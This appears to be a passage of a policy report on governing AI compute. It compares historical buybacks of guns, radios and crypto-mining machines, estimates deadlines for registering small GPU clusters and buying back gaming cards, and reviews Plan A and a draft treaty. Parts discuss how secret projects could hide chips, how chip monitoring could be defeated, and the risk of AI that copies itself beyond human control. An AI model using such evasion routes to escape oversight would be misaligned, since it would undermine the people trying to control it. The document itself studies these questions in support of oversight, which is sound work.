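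### Four campaigns against things people already owned

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, Australia. Twelve days later the federal and state governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and to buy them from their owners. Most states ran the scheme from October 1996 to September 1997. Every state used the same price list, which an expert committee had based on market value, so owners could not get a better price in another state. According to the Australian National Audit Office, most owners were satisfied with what they received. Owners received about A$304 million in total, which the government raised through a one-off increase in a health insurance levy.

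Nobody knew how many of the banned guns existed. Reuter and Mouzos give estimates that the scheme collected between 40% and 80% of them, which implies a total of 0.8 to 1.6 million. The state of Victoria had better information because it kept a register, which listed 220,000 of the newly banned guns. Owners there handed in about 210,000, but a fifth of those had never been registered. These figures imply that owners handed in about three-quarters of the registered guns, though Reuter and Mouzos put the share at about 70%.

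New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in April 2019, four weeks after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. By February 2020, owners had handed in 61,332 guns or had them modified to comply with the law (Newstalk ZB, *Auditor-General report shows gun buyback admin costs nearly double estimate*). The police had estimated that the country had between 50,000 and 240,000 banned guns. The Auditor-General, who reviewed the buyback, could not tell how well it had worked without a better estimate. The opposition National Party complained that customs and police both kept records of legal imports but had never reconciled them (statement on Scoop, *Gun buyback scheme not worth the money spent*).

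According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*, the New Zealand police held 605 collection events. That is about one event for every hundred guns, so collecting 100 million gaming cards at the same rate would take a million events.

On May 13, 1943, the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered everyone to hand in their radios, to stop people from listening to Radio Oranje, the Dutch government-in-exile's program from London. *Beschlagnahmung Radiogeräte*, a short account on a website about the writer Curt Bloch, reports that the Germans confiscated 840,000 of the country's 1.2 million sets and that the Dutch hid the rest. These figures are best treated as approximate. Crypto Museum's *Radio Oranje* says that people who kept a radio risked a heavy fine or death. Many households handed in one set and kept another, and employees of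 the electronics company Philips secretly built receivers small enough to fit in cigar boxes.

China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining targeted an activity rather than a type of machine. Officials began closing mines in May 2021 and declared all such mining illegal in September. University of Cambridge researchers, who estimate each country's share of Bitcoin mining from computers' internet addresses, put China's share at 46% in April 2021, zero in July and August, and 22% in September. They suspected that some miners had hidden behind foreign internet addresses over the summer. Others had shipped their machines to countries such as Kazakhstan and the United States, where the machines kept running. In November 2025 Reuters reported an industry estimate that put China's share at 14%.

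| Campaign | Collected or stopped | Estimated stock | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | 640,000 guns | 0.8 to 1.6 million | 20 to 60% |
| Victoria, registered guns only | 154,000 to 168,000 | 220,000 | 24 to 30% |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 61,332 guns | Up to 240,000 | Up to 74% |
| Netherlands, 1943 | 840,000 radios | 1.2 million | 30% |
| China, 2021 | 24 percentage points of world Bitcoin mining by September | 46% of world mining in April | About half |

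The low end of the New Zealand police estimate is below the number of guns the scheme dealt with, so that figure was certainly too low. The share of guns the scheme missed could be anywhere from almost nothing to about three-quarters.

### Why some campaigns collected more than others

A list of owners seems to have helped. Victoria had its gun register, and the Germans had names and addresses from a radio license fee they had introduced in 1941. They also used other records. EHRI's *Stukken betreffende het in beslag nemen van radiotoestellen*, an entry in a catalog of wartime archives, describes a confiscation file that includes registers of radio sales. Another file listed by EHRI contains anonymous tips about people who still had a radio.

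Public support may have mattered as much as records. Police in Tasmania, where the massacre happened, estimated that owners there surrendered 90% of the banned guns. In New South Wales and Queensland, where the gun lobby was stronger, the share may have been only half.

Dutch radio owners received no payment and could face the death penalty, while gun owners in Victoria received market value. Yet the authorities collected about 70% of the known items in both places. The comparison is rough, since many Dutch people saw keeping a radio as resistance to an enemy, but it suggests that severe penalties cannot make up for a lack of consent. Payment can also bring in unregistered items, as it did in Victoria.

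How well penalties deter people depends on the chance of being caught. A typist in Amsterdam, whose diary entry for June 4, 1943 appears in DBNL's *Typiste, 28 jaar*, planned to hand in nothing unless the checks turned out to be strict. She thought the Germans had too much to sort through to keep track. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Nazi Police Raids* (1943) reported that raids on a small part of the urban population had found many hidden radio sets, though Allied newspapers had reason to exaggerate Dutch defiance. In New South Wales, possessing a banned gun carried a sentence of up to 14 years. But in a study of 284 people convicted of the lesser crime of having a gun without a license, only 11 had gone to prison. Most had been fined, and the average fine was A$439.

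How easily officials could detect an item in use also mattered. A cryptocurrency mine uses a lot of electricity all day, so Chinese officials could find the large ones. A gun kept in a cupboard or a radio played quietly is harder to detect.

Owners tend to give up whatever they need least. Reuter and Mouzos cite research on voluntary buybacks in American cities, which collected many guns in obsolete calibers and few of the pistols that young offenders preferred. The Dutch also tried to give up their least useful radios. The typist's diary mentions newspaper warnings against trading in old sets, because the Germans wanted radios that worked. A computer buyback would probably collect mostly broken laptops and ten-year-old cards unless it paid according to speed and memory.

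Even a successful buyback may reduce numbers only temporarily. Predavec, Grundy and Campbell (2025), in *Australian gun control*, found that Australia now has more guns than ever and still has no national register. People can legally buy types of gun that the ban doesn't cover, so the total rose again even though the ban remained. A computer buyback would fail in the same way if shops kept selling unmonitored machines.

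### Where computers differ

Most people never owned a banned gun, but almost every household has a phone or a computer and uses it daily. Computer owners would therefore have at least as much reason to resist as Dutch radio listeners did. They would also be harder to trace, because most machines have never been registered. An owner could hand in a PC but keep its gaming card, which fits in a drawer.

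A government could give computer owners a newer machine that is monitored but otherwise does everything the old one did, whereas the Dutch got nothing in return for their radios. In the summer of 2009 the US government offered drivers up to $4,500 toward a more efficient car if they gave up an old one, and dealers had to destroy the old engine. Drivers exchanged nearly 700,000 cars in about a month, and the government spent $2.85 billion. A similar offer for computers might collect a much larger share than the gun buybacks did, especially from people with no strong feelings about monitoring, but it would not attract the few who wanted a machine because it was unmonitored.

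The machines that remain would also matter more than leftover guns did. If a buyback of 10 million high-end gaming cards missed 30%, the remaining 3 million would together match the speed of 300,000 to 1 million H100s, and each could still run a finished model. A single machine can serve many people. Kuitenbrouwer (2022), in *The Traces of a Media War*, notes that Dutch people who kept listening to the radio in secret spread what they heard through illegal newspapers.

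A country's buyback does not cover machines abroad, which can be brought in to replace the ones it collects. Reuter and Mouzos point out that Australia was unusually well placed for its gun buyback because it has no land borders and made almost no guns for private buyers. If a country with a fifth of the world's gaming cards refused to take part in an international buyback, 40 million cards would remain, together about as fast as 1.2 million H100s. Its dealers could also sell cards to people in countries that had just got rid of theirs. Owners in participating countries could quickly move their machines to places where they are still legal, as China's cryptocurrency miners did.

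### Hoarding before a ban

People who expect a ban can buy more machines, hide the ones they have or send them abroad before it takes effect. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter US export controls, which came two months later.

A year's warning would allow many more unmonitored machines to be sold before a ban began. If a rush to buy gaming cards raised yearly sales by half, from 40 million to 60 million, there would be 60 million more unmonitored cards in use by the time the ban began. For AI chips, even a normal year's sales would be a problem, since the 33 million H100-equivalents probably sold in 2026 exceed the whole stock at the end of 2025. Factories could not expand quickly enough for a large surge on top of that, but hoarders could outbid other customers.

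Governments have limited this problem by restricting sales before collecting. New Zealand moved the guns into a more restricted license class six days after the Christchurch attack, so most people could not legally buy one while Parliament prepared the ban. The Germans banned the sale of radios in December 1941, 17 months before they ordered people to hand them in. For computers, a milder step would be to require sellers to record every buyer from the day of the announcement. Machines sold before then would still be missing from the records, but hoarders could no longer buy more anonymously from shops.

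Scher and colleagues warned that bringing in clusters in stages could also give governments more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers. Their draft treaty forbids owners to split a large cluster into smaller, exempt ones, but an owner who did so before the treaty took effect might leave little evidence.

A public agency could reduce the incentive to hoard by acting as a buyer of last resort, promising to buy any unmonitored machine at a published price. Just before the ban, shops and bankrupt cloud companies might otherwise sell their stock cheaply to anyone. Australia compensated gun dealers for their stock and for lost business. An open offer can also persuade people to act early. Owners in Britain handed in nearly 25,000 small-caliber handguns while they were still legal, because they expected a wider ban.

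The offer would need conditions, because a guaranteed price makes owning a machine less risky. Reuter and Mouzos warn that gun buybacks can encourage people to acquire guns for this reason. The agency could limit the offer to machines made before the announcement and lower the price every month to discourage owners from waiting. With a 5% monthly cut, the payment for a card would fall from $500 to $270 after a year. The agency would also need a separate price for each model. If it paid $500 for any card, traders could buy old V100 data-center chips for $60 each and make $440 on every one.

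No buyback offer would persuade someone who wanted the machine for secret work. After a ban, the agency would also have to compete with illegal buyers. After Australia's ban, police in New South Wales found that four of the five gun models they checked sold illegally for at least four times the legal price. A similar markup on gaming cards would make selling to the agency less attractive, but it would also make hidden clusters more expensive. At four times the legal price, matching the speed of 16 H100s with high-end gaming cards would cost between $480,000 and $1.6 million, instead of $120,000 to $400,000.

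The agency could do the most good by buying retired data-center chips before they reach resellers. At the March 2026 eBay price, a million A100s would cost $1.9 billion.

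## Comparing the time needed with the time available

Based on the estimates so far, governments that started now could register small clusters about a year before those clusters become dangerous. Ordinary replacement would be too slow for every class of machine.

### The combined timetable

Times in the table are in years from the end of 2026 unless another unit is given. A machine becomes dangerous at the crossing time calculated earlier, when it could start a one-year training run that produces a dangerous model. The dates assume that training such a model would take 10^26 FLOP today, that this requirement falls sixfold each year, and that machines run at peak speed.

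Manufacturers are assumed to need four years to put a governance feature into new machines, the upper end of Aarne, Fist and Withers's estimate for built-in meters. Old machines then go out of use at the half-lives used earlier (five years for AI chips) until 1% remain. A buyback starts when monitored replacements go on sale, because before then owners could spend the money on another unmonitored machine. Collecting gaming cards then takes a year and a half, about as long as Australia needed to ban and buy back guns. Collecting servers, PCs and phones takes as long as manufacturing their replacements.

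| Class | Years until dangerous | Registration | Retrofit | Replacement, to 1% | Buyback | Margin of the fastest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 1,000 H100s | 0.6 | 10 days | 3 to 7 | 37 | Not needed | 0.6 |
| Cluster of 100 H100s | 1.9 | 100 days | 3 to 7 | 37 | Not needed | 1.6 |
| Cluster of 16 H100s | 3.0 | 2 | 3 to 7 | 37 | Not needed | 1.0 |
| High-end gaming card | 5.8 | No records | Incomplete | 27 to 37 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
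| Ordinary server | 7.7 | Company inventories only | 3 to 7, if owners report them | 27 | 9 | 0.7 to 4.7 |
| PC | 8.0 | No records | Incomplete | 32 | 10 | −2.0 |
| Phone | 8.4 | Network records only | Incomplete | 23 | 8.2 | 0.2 |

The table has no row for clusters of more than about 3,000 H100s because they can already perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. Governments can do no more than register these clusters as fast as possible.

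The one-year margin for a cluster of 16 H100s depends on the draft treaty's two-year timetable for registration, which is optimistic for clusters this small. A cluster of 90 H100s has the same deadline but would become dangerous after two years, leaving no margin. Officials would still have some extra time, because the training run takes months and an inspector who finds the cluster partway through can stop the run.

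Waiting for existing gaming cards to go out of use takes 27 years with the half-life of 3.5 years estimated earlier. It takes 37 years with a half-life of five years, which allows for resale and for cards kept in drawers. A high-end card becomes dangerous in about six years. Waiting 37 years would be soon enough only if the computing needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of no more than 1.3 a year, and waiting 27 years only if it fell by no more than 1.5. Even at the rate of slightly under twofold a year that Patel and Han measured for very small models, the card would become dangerous in about 16 years.

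Buybacks would work less well than they appear to in the table. The margin for gaming cards, 0.3 years (about four months), is counted from the day the scheme closes. A scheme that did as well as Victoria's purchase of registered guns would still miss about 30% of the cards.

### Why 1% is too many

Reducing a stock of cards to 1% of its original size is a sensible goal when training a dangerous model takes thousands of them working together, because a secret project would struggle to collect enough. Once one card can train such a model, every remaining card is dangerous by itself.

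If there are 10 million high-end gaming cards, 1% is 100,000. Suppose each of their owners has a one-in-a-million chance of training a dangerous model in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 10%

If the chance is one in 100,000 per owner, the total chance rises to 63%. Both rates are invented for illustration, but people who keep a card through a long effort to remove such cards are probably more likely than average to misuse it. Reducing 10 million cards to one would take 23 half-lives, or about 80 years.

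Unmonitored sales would end after four years, and the cards would become dangerous less than two years later. If a government only waited, about 70% of the cards, or 7 million, would still work at that point, far more than 1%.

### How the margins change

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each entry is the margin in years, and a negative number means the program would finish too late.

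| Change | 16 H100s, registered in 2 years | Gaming cards, bought back in 5.5 years | Gaming cards, worn down to 1% in 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.3 | −21 |
| Threefold yearly progress | 2.8 | 3.9 | −18 |
| Twentyfold yearly progress | −0.2 | −2.0 | −24 |
| Sixfold for two years, then sixtyfold | 0.4 | −1.8 | −24 |
| Dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP | −0.3 | −1.0 | −23 |
| Dangerous model takes 10^28 FLOP | 3.5 | 2.9 | −19 |
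| Work starts one year late | 0.0 | −0.7 | −22 |
| Work starts two years late | −1.0 | −1.7 | −23 |
| Weights of a dangerous model become public now | −2.0 | −4.5 | −26 |

Waiting for replacement fails in every row, so the case against relying on it doesn't depend on knowing the rate of progress or the danger line. Whether registration and buybacks succeed depends on assumptions that nobody can settle today. Governments could start registering small clusters three years late and still finish in time if the danger line is at 10^28 FLOP, but they are already about four months late if it is at 10^25.

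The row with accelerating progress is plausible. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). That is two years away, the same amount of time the treaty allows for finding the small clusters.

The worst case in the table is that someone publishes a dangerous model's weights, because others could then use the model without training it. Officials would have no time left to bring small clusters under oversight, and about a year for high-end gaming cards. Registering the clusters would still help officials find misuse, but it would be too late to prevent the model from being created. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further copying if only a limited group had the weights, though they would struggle to confirm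 that they had succeeded.

### Which losses governments could reverse

The timetable defines the danger in terms of hardware and algorithms. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a wider view in August 2026, listing 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rating how hard each would be to undo.

| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods that need far less training compute; development of a dangerous model; release of that model; release of AI that can operate and copy itself without people |
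| Difficult | Losing track of existing hardware; losing track of new hardware; training across scattered clusters; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to allow inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Most of the reversible losses are political. A new government can admit inspectors or enforce a rule that its predecessor ignored. If operators learn to defeat the monitoring on their chips, countries can instead switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states check that the chips have no power, although nobody can then use them.

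By contrast, nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm. Deleting a dangerous model is almost as hard to guarantee. Ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves more as it runs, and the developer may try to keep one. A country that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival.

The pathways also make one another worse. Untracked chips make algorithmic progress more dangerous, because each improvement then works on more unmonitored machines. Scattered training has a similar effect, since it lets a project combine clusters that are individually too small to register. According to Barnett, eight of the 15 pathways could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model. That model could then leak or, if it can do AI research, make limits on human researchers much less useful. The computing requirement would then fall faster, and smaller machines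 would be enough sooner.

These connections make some of the reversible losses more serious than their rating suggests. Suppose a country refuses inspections for five years and then agrees to them. Chips that its companies bought and scattered in the meantime will still be hard to find, and any dangerous model the companies trained may exist in many copies. Governments should therefore judge a delay by what could happen during it as well as by how easily they could end it.

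Barnett's ratings are his own judgments. He gives no probabilities or dates, so his analysis cannot show whether governments have two years or twenty, but it does help them decide which losses to prevent first.

### Why the last safe moment may go unnoticed

Barnett doubts that governments would recognize the right moment if they planned to wait until the danger was close and then act quickly. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to test whether a model could start a chain of ever more capable successors. Nobody can tell before training a model what it will be able to do, and benchmark scores do not translate reliably into levels of risk.

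Anthropic's disclosure that its models took much less computing than outsiders had thought is a small example of the problem. An overseer relying on the outside estimates would have set the danger line too high and put every date in the timetable too late. With sixfold progress a year, a tenfold overestimate makes the dates 1.3 years too late, which is more than the margin for a cluster of 16 H100s.

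The slow programs have an even earlier deadline. At the central estimates, a single gaming card will be able to start training a dangerous model in late 2032. To have monitored cards on sale and finish a buyback by then, manufacturers must start work on the governance feature by about April 2027. Missing that date would cause no visible problem at the time, but officials would still be collecting cards in late 2032.

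### The longer period that AI 2040 expects

The AI Futures Project expects there to be much more time. In AI 2040, it says it thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without strong action. Under Plan A, it thinks hidden chips would probably not ruin the delay before 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, summarizes estimates from the plan's technical supplements. Inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to train military AI would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander estimates that in a few decades, dangerous training will be possible on the kind of hardware a university owns. After that, he writes, any deal between rivals would have to depend on trust, since anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

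These periods seem to conflict with the timetable above mainly because the two estimates use different definitions of danger. The timetable is for when someone could match a leading model of 2026. At the end of that year, 1.5% of the world's AI chips is about 750,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in five days at 30% of peak speed. The AI 2040 estimate for hidden chips is for when a secret project could build AI that rapidly improves itself and gives one country power over the others, which would take years of experiments as well as one large training run.

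The plan also assumes that the deal slows algorithmic progress. Even if training a dangerous model would take 10^28 FLOP today, a cluster of 16 H100s would be able to do it 5.5 years from now if algorithmic progress cut the compute needed sixfold each year. To delay that to 20 years, the yearly reduction would have to fall to a factor of about 1.6. Governments might therefore have "a few decades" only if they restrain research.

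One reader of the plan questioned why a hidden Chinese project would take so long to build superintelligence. In one branch of the scenario, the pause takes full effect in 2030, about a year before open competition would have produced superintelligence, but the reader calculated that the hidden project would take until about 2044. AI Futures Project replied that computing power drives progress and that the project would have little of it. The branch gives the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has around 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research and development. AI Futures Project conceded that the result also depends on how many new algorithms reach the project from outside.

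According to a comment in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team estimates around a 10% chance that an undetected secret project will reach AI better than top human experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or become much weaker by then. By these estimates, the political risk of the deal failing or weakening is a greater threat to the extra time than hidden chips are.

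A collapse would also leave the world with far more computing than it had at the start. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* notes that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040 while the deal held back software. If the deal then failed, AI could improve much faster than it would have in 2030. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo answers that if the deal breaks down, the countries should destroy the data centers built after it. They would have to do this just as they stopped cooperating.

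The longer estimate, like the argument that old chips lose their share, is most useful for dangers in which a lead matters. For dangers such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, the time available still depends on when a small machine can train or run a sufficiently capable model.

### Acting early or waiting for better evidence

Waiting has advantages. A government that acted on the highest estimate of algorithmic progress could spend billions of dollars and intrude on millions of people for nothing. Early governance features might also be weak or hard to replace. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok raised a related objection to Plan A. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarizes it unsympathetically as the claim that anyone who had responded to the same exponential trend earlier would have acted too soon and looked foolish.

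A weakness of Barnett's argument for caution is that, if nobody can recognize the last safe moment, it supports acting immediately in every year, whatever the evidence. It can justify precautions that impose little burden, but justifying the confiscation of people's computers requires other evidence as well.

The programs can be compared by how much each would have to reduce the risk of a catastrophe to be worth its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $12 trillion, about a tenth of the world's yearly output. The $9 billion buyback and storage of small clusters would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points. The $26 billion purchase of high-end gaming cards would need to lower it by about 0.2 points, and the $3 trillion purchase of every PC and phone by 25 points. A worse catastrophe would make all three easier to justify. The calculation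 leaves out the loss of privacy, which would be greatest for the programs that cover devices in people's homes.

Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that owners could declare. The first equipment to monitor these centers would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new site. Astral Codex Ten reports that the equipment could be ready in one to two years. Scher and colleagues expect strong protection to take longer, between two and five years.

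Delay can also make the job larger. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if it took effect today, but they expect each year of delay to make it more likely that hardware spreads, supply chains widen and AI speeds up its own development. Barnett adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, though most remain in American data centers. He would limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead. These buyers could still do their work, and officials would have fewer clusters to find later.

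Governments can start acting while they are still learning how much time they have. Barnett proposes requiring developers to report their hardware stockpiles and their models' capabilities. If the reports also covered training compute, officials could estimate the danger line and the rate of progress from companies' own figures, which are better than outside guesses. The reports would also start the register of clusters.

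The programs also have different deadlines for a decision. At the central estimates, governments would have to begin registering small clusters within a year, and manufacturers would have to begin developing a feature for gaming cards within four months. Governments would not have to decide whether to buy back the existing cards until about 2031, when the first monitored replacements would be ready. By then they would have four more years of measurements, and if progress had been only threefold a year from the start, they could delay the purchase until the mid-2030s.

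## Gaining time by limiting research and new hardware

Governments that cannot bring ordinary machines under oversight in time can try to delay when those machines become dangerous. They could slow the research that reduces the computing power a dangerous model needs, limit new consumer hardware, or stop anyone from making or releasing such a model. They could also leave home computers without oversight and prepare for attacks.

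### The case for restricting AI research

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict AI research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea," but argue that AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

Steady progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Scher and his co-authors doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They also worry about sudden advances. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. At the central planning rate of sixfold a year, another advance of that size would bring every date in the timetable forward by 1.1 years, which is more than the margin for either a 16-chip cluster or a gaming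 card. A method other than deep learning might need so little computing that limits on chips would have little effect.

The treaty would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that work across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. It could also cover research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would stay legal. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

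The closest precedent for limiting AI research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Supreme Court has never settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine, *The Progressive*, before the Court could rule. Until 1996 the United States also restricted exports of encryption as if it were a weapon, but strong encryption spread anyway. AI algorithms are more like encryption than bombs, since a person who learns one needs no rare material to use it.

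### How inspectors would check

Few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, and estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they work.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Auditors could work full time inside AI companies, as government inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors could check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done banned research.

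Finding secret projects would take search warrants, sting operations and rewards for informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other measures on the list are weaker, because researchers might trick the code-reading AI and scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

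Scher also expects a ban to discourage most people from trying. He guesses that if the research became illegal and disreputable, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the computing needed would fall 1.2-fold a year at the 10% level instead of sixfold. That is slower than the 1.6-fold yearly fall that would give governments two decades in the earlier example. But progress might slow much less than effort, because a government that broke the ban in secret could assemble some of the best researchers and have them work with few distractions.

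### How much computing past advances needed

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap on computing might slow them without anyone controlling what they think or publish. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by measuring how much computing past advances had required. He listed 36 pretraining advances used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each advance, he used the original paper to add up the operations needed to train every model in its experiments, and noted the speed of the hardware.

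The table gives five of his examples. The last column shows how long it would take to repeat the published experiments on 16 H100s running at peak speed. That is the largest cluster the draft treaty would exempt.

| Advance | Purpose | Total FLOP | Hardware used, H100-equivalents | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 | 9 minutes |
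| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 | 42 minutes |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps training stable at lower cost | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 | 2.4 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up part of the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | 11 hours |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides a model's memory needs among many chips | Negligible | 50 | Too few chips |

Nine of the 36 advances took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result.

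A cap of either eight H100s or about 10^21 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the advances. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress much. The treaty would exempt clusters of 16 H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of even that size. A single RTX 4090, the top gaming card of 2022, could repeat the transformer experiments in about three days at peak speed.

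These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing to confirm that ideas work in large models, so the advances took more computing than the figures show. The study also counts every advance equally, although the half that needed more computing may have been more valuable. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips could have run them for longer or planned their experiments more carefully. The sample includes only what developers of open models disclosed about pretraining.

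The computing used for each advance has also been growing. Excluding advances that used a negligible amount, the number of operations rose 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed rose 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the typical advance in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A 16-chip limit would then hinder far more research than it would have in the past, unless researchers have been using more chips mainly because more were available.

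Another reason to expect more from caps is that some advances pay off mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes: replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Ideas that look good in small tests often fail in large ones, so a cap would make it hard to find out which ideas work at the frontier.

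Caps would do less to prevent training on gaming cards. A method that helps somebody train on a single card can be tested on a single card. Caps could also make such methods more common. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because companies kept buying more chips. If companies could no longer do so, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on small machines, a possibility Barnett also raises. A government worried about home computers would therefore need to restrict research as well as chips.

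### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and prison sentences work only on people, but Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. However, inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than the law would let them monitor a person.

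The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption becomes less reliable with each new generation of models. Barnett argues that once a model can do AI research, overseers would have to check what finished models are working on.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that the first systems able to automate all of AI development could produce much better systems within months, on the same chips. A fixed supply of chips would limit how many experiments they could run at once, and each new model might take months to train. Forethought considers both obstacles real but thinks more efficient experiments and training could get around them.

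Limits on computing would still help. *Plan A*, an AI Futures Project post listing open research questions about the plan, estimates that an AI-driven burst of progress would go six times slower with a tenth of the research computing (80% confidence interval: 3.5 to 8 times). If the same slowdown applied to all algorithmic progress from now on, the computing needed for a given capability would fall 1.35-fold a year instead of sixfold. A high-end gaming card would then become dangerous after about 35 years instead of 5.8, or after 20 years at the low end of the interval. In 35 years, ordinary replacement would remove roughly 99% of today's cards. The estimate is a guess about research done by AI systems, but it suggests that a large cut in research computing could gain more time than a buyback or a retrofit.

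Plan A would forbid rapid progress driven by automated research, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan would also require companies to publish the research behind their models, which is nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach to publication. Outsiders could then spot a dangerous method and object to it, and companies would gain less by racing to discover one.

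But a published method stays public even if governments later ban it. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with an AI that keeps learning on the job. Regulators disagree about the danger, and after the two countries' presidents bargain, both countries ban the technique. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, reproduces a passage conceding that such a discovery would be "a huge gift" to any secret project. Anyone with a gaming graphics card could read about it too. The AI Futures Project would like to encourage methods that work only at large scale, and so help only legal projects, but lists how to do this as an open question.

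### Plan A's rules for new consumer hardware

The AI Futures Project released Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a proposal to slow research, make AI companies more open and spread power among more companies and countries. Plan A's hardware rules apply mainly to AI chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that chip factories, their customers and the data centers housing the chips would have to register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and either the United States or China would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely.

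People could keep their phones and laptops. The plan would limit new consumer hardware only if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, which Astral Codex Ten expects in the mid-2030s. Tradable permits could then raise prices and hold down sales, but chips redesigned so they cannot train AI would need no permits.

The trigger measures how much hardware factories make but not how much a dangerous model needs. At sixfold progress a year, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the world's hardware in less than five months. By the end of 2035 they would have cut the computing needed about ten million-fold, and the limit on production would come far too late. At 1.35-fold progress the cut would be only 15-fold. The rule therefore makes sense only if the plan's limits on research succeed. A better trigger would be the number of dangerous models that a year's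 output of consumer chips could train, based on the latest estimate of the computing required.

Redesign would also take a long time to affect the machines in use. If shops stopped selling the old kind of gaming card in 2035, about a tenth of those cards would still work in 2047.

The draft treaty has milder rules for consumer chips. Member countries could trade them freely with each other, but exports to other countries would need approval and tracking. For AI chips, the treaty's Executive Council could limit yearly production to what is needed to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. Scher and colleagues suggest ending AI chip production if inspectors could not track the new chips.

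### Whether a chip can be good at games and bad at training

Plan A's redesign assumes that manufacturers can separate graphics from AI. The two tasks overlap heavily because both apply the same simple arithmetic to millions of numbers at once. This overlap is why some gaming cards can substitute for data-center chips, as IAPS found.

Recent gaming cards contain special circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI training. The RTX 4090's matrix circuits perform 165 trillion operations per second in the mode best suited to training, and 330 trillion in a less precise one. Its general-purpose circuits, which games need, perform 83 trillion. Removing the matrix circuits would therefore make training two to four times slower, which amounts to a delay of five to nine months if progress is sixfold a year. Players would notice the loss because many games use those circuits to sharpen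 images and add frames.

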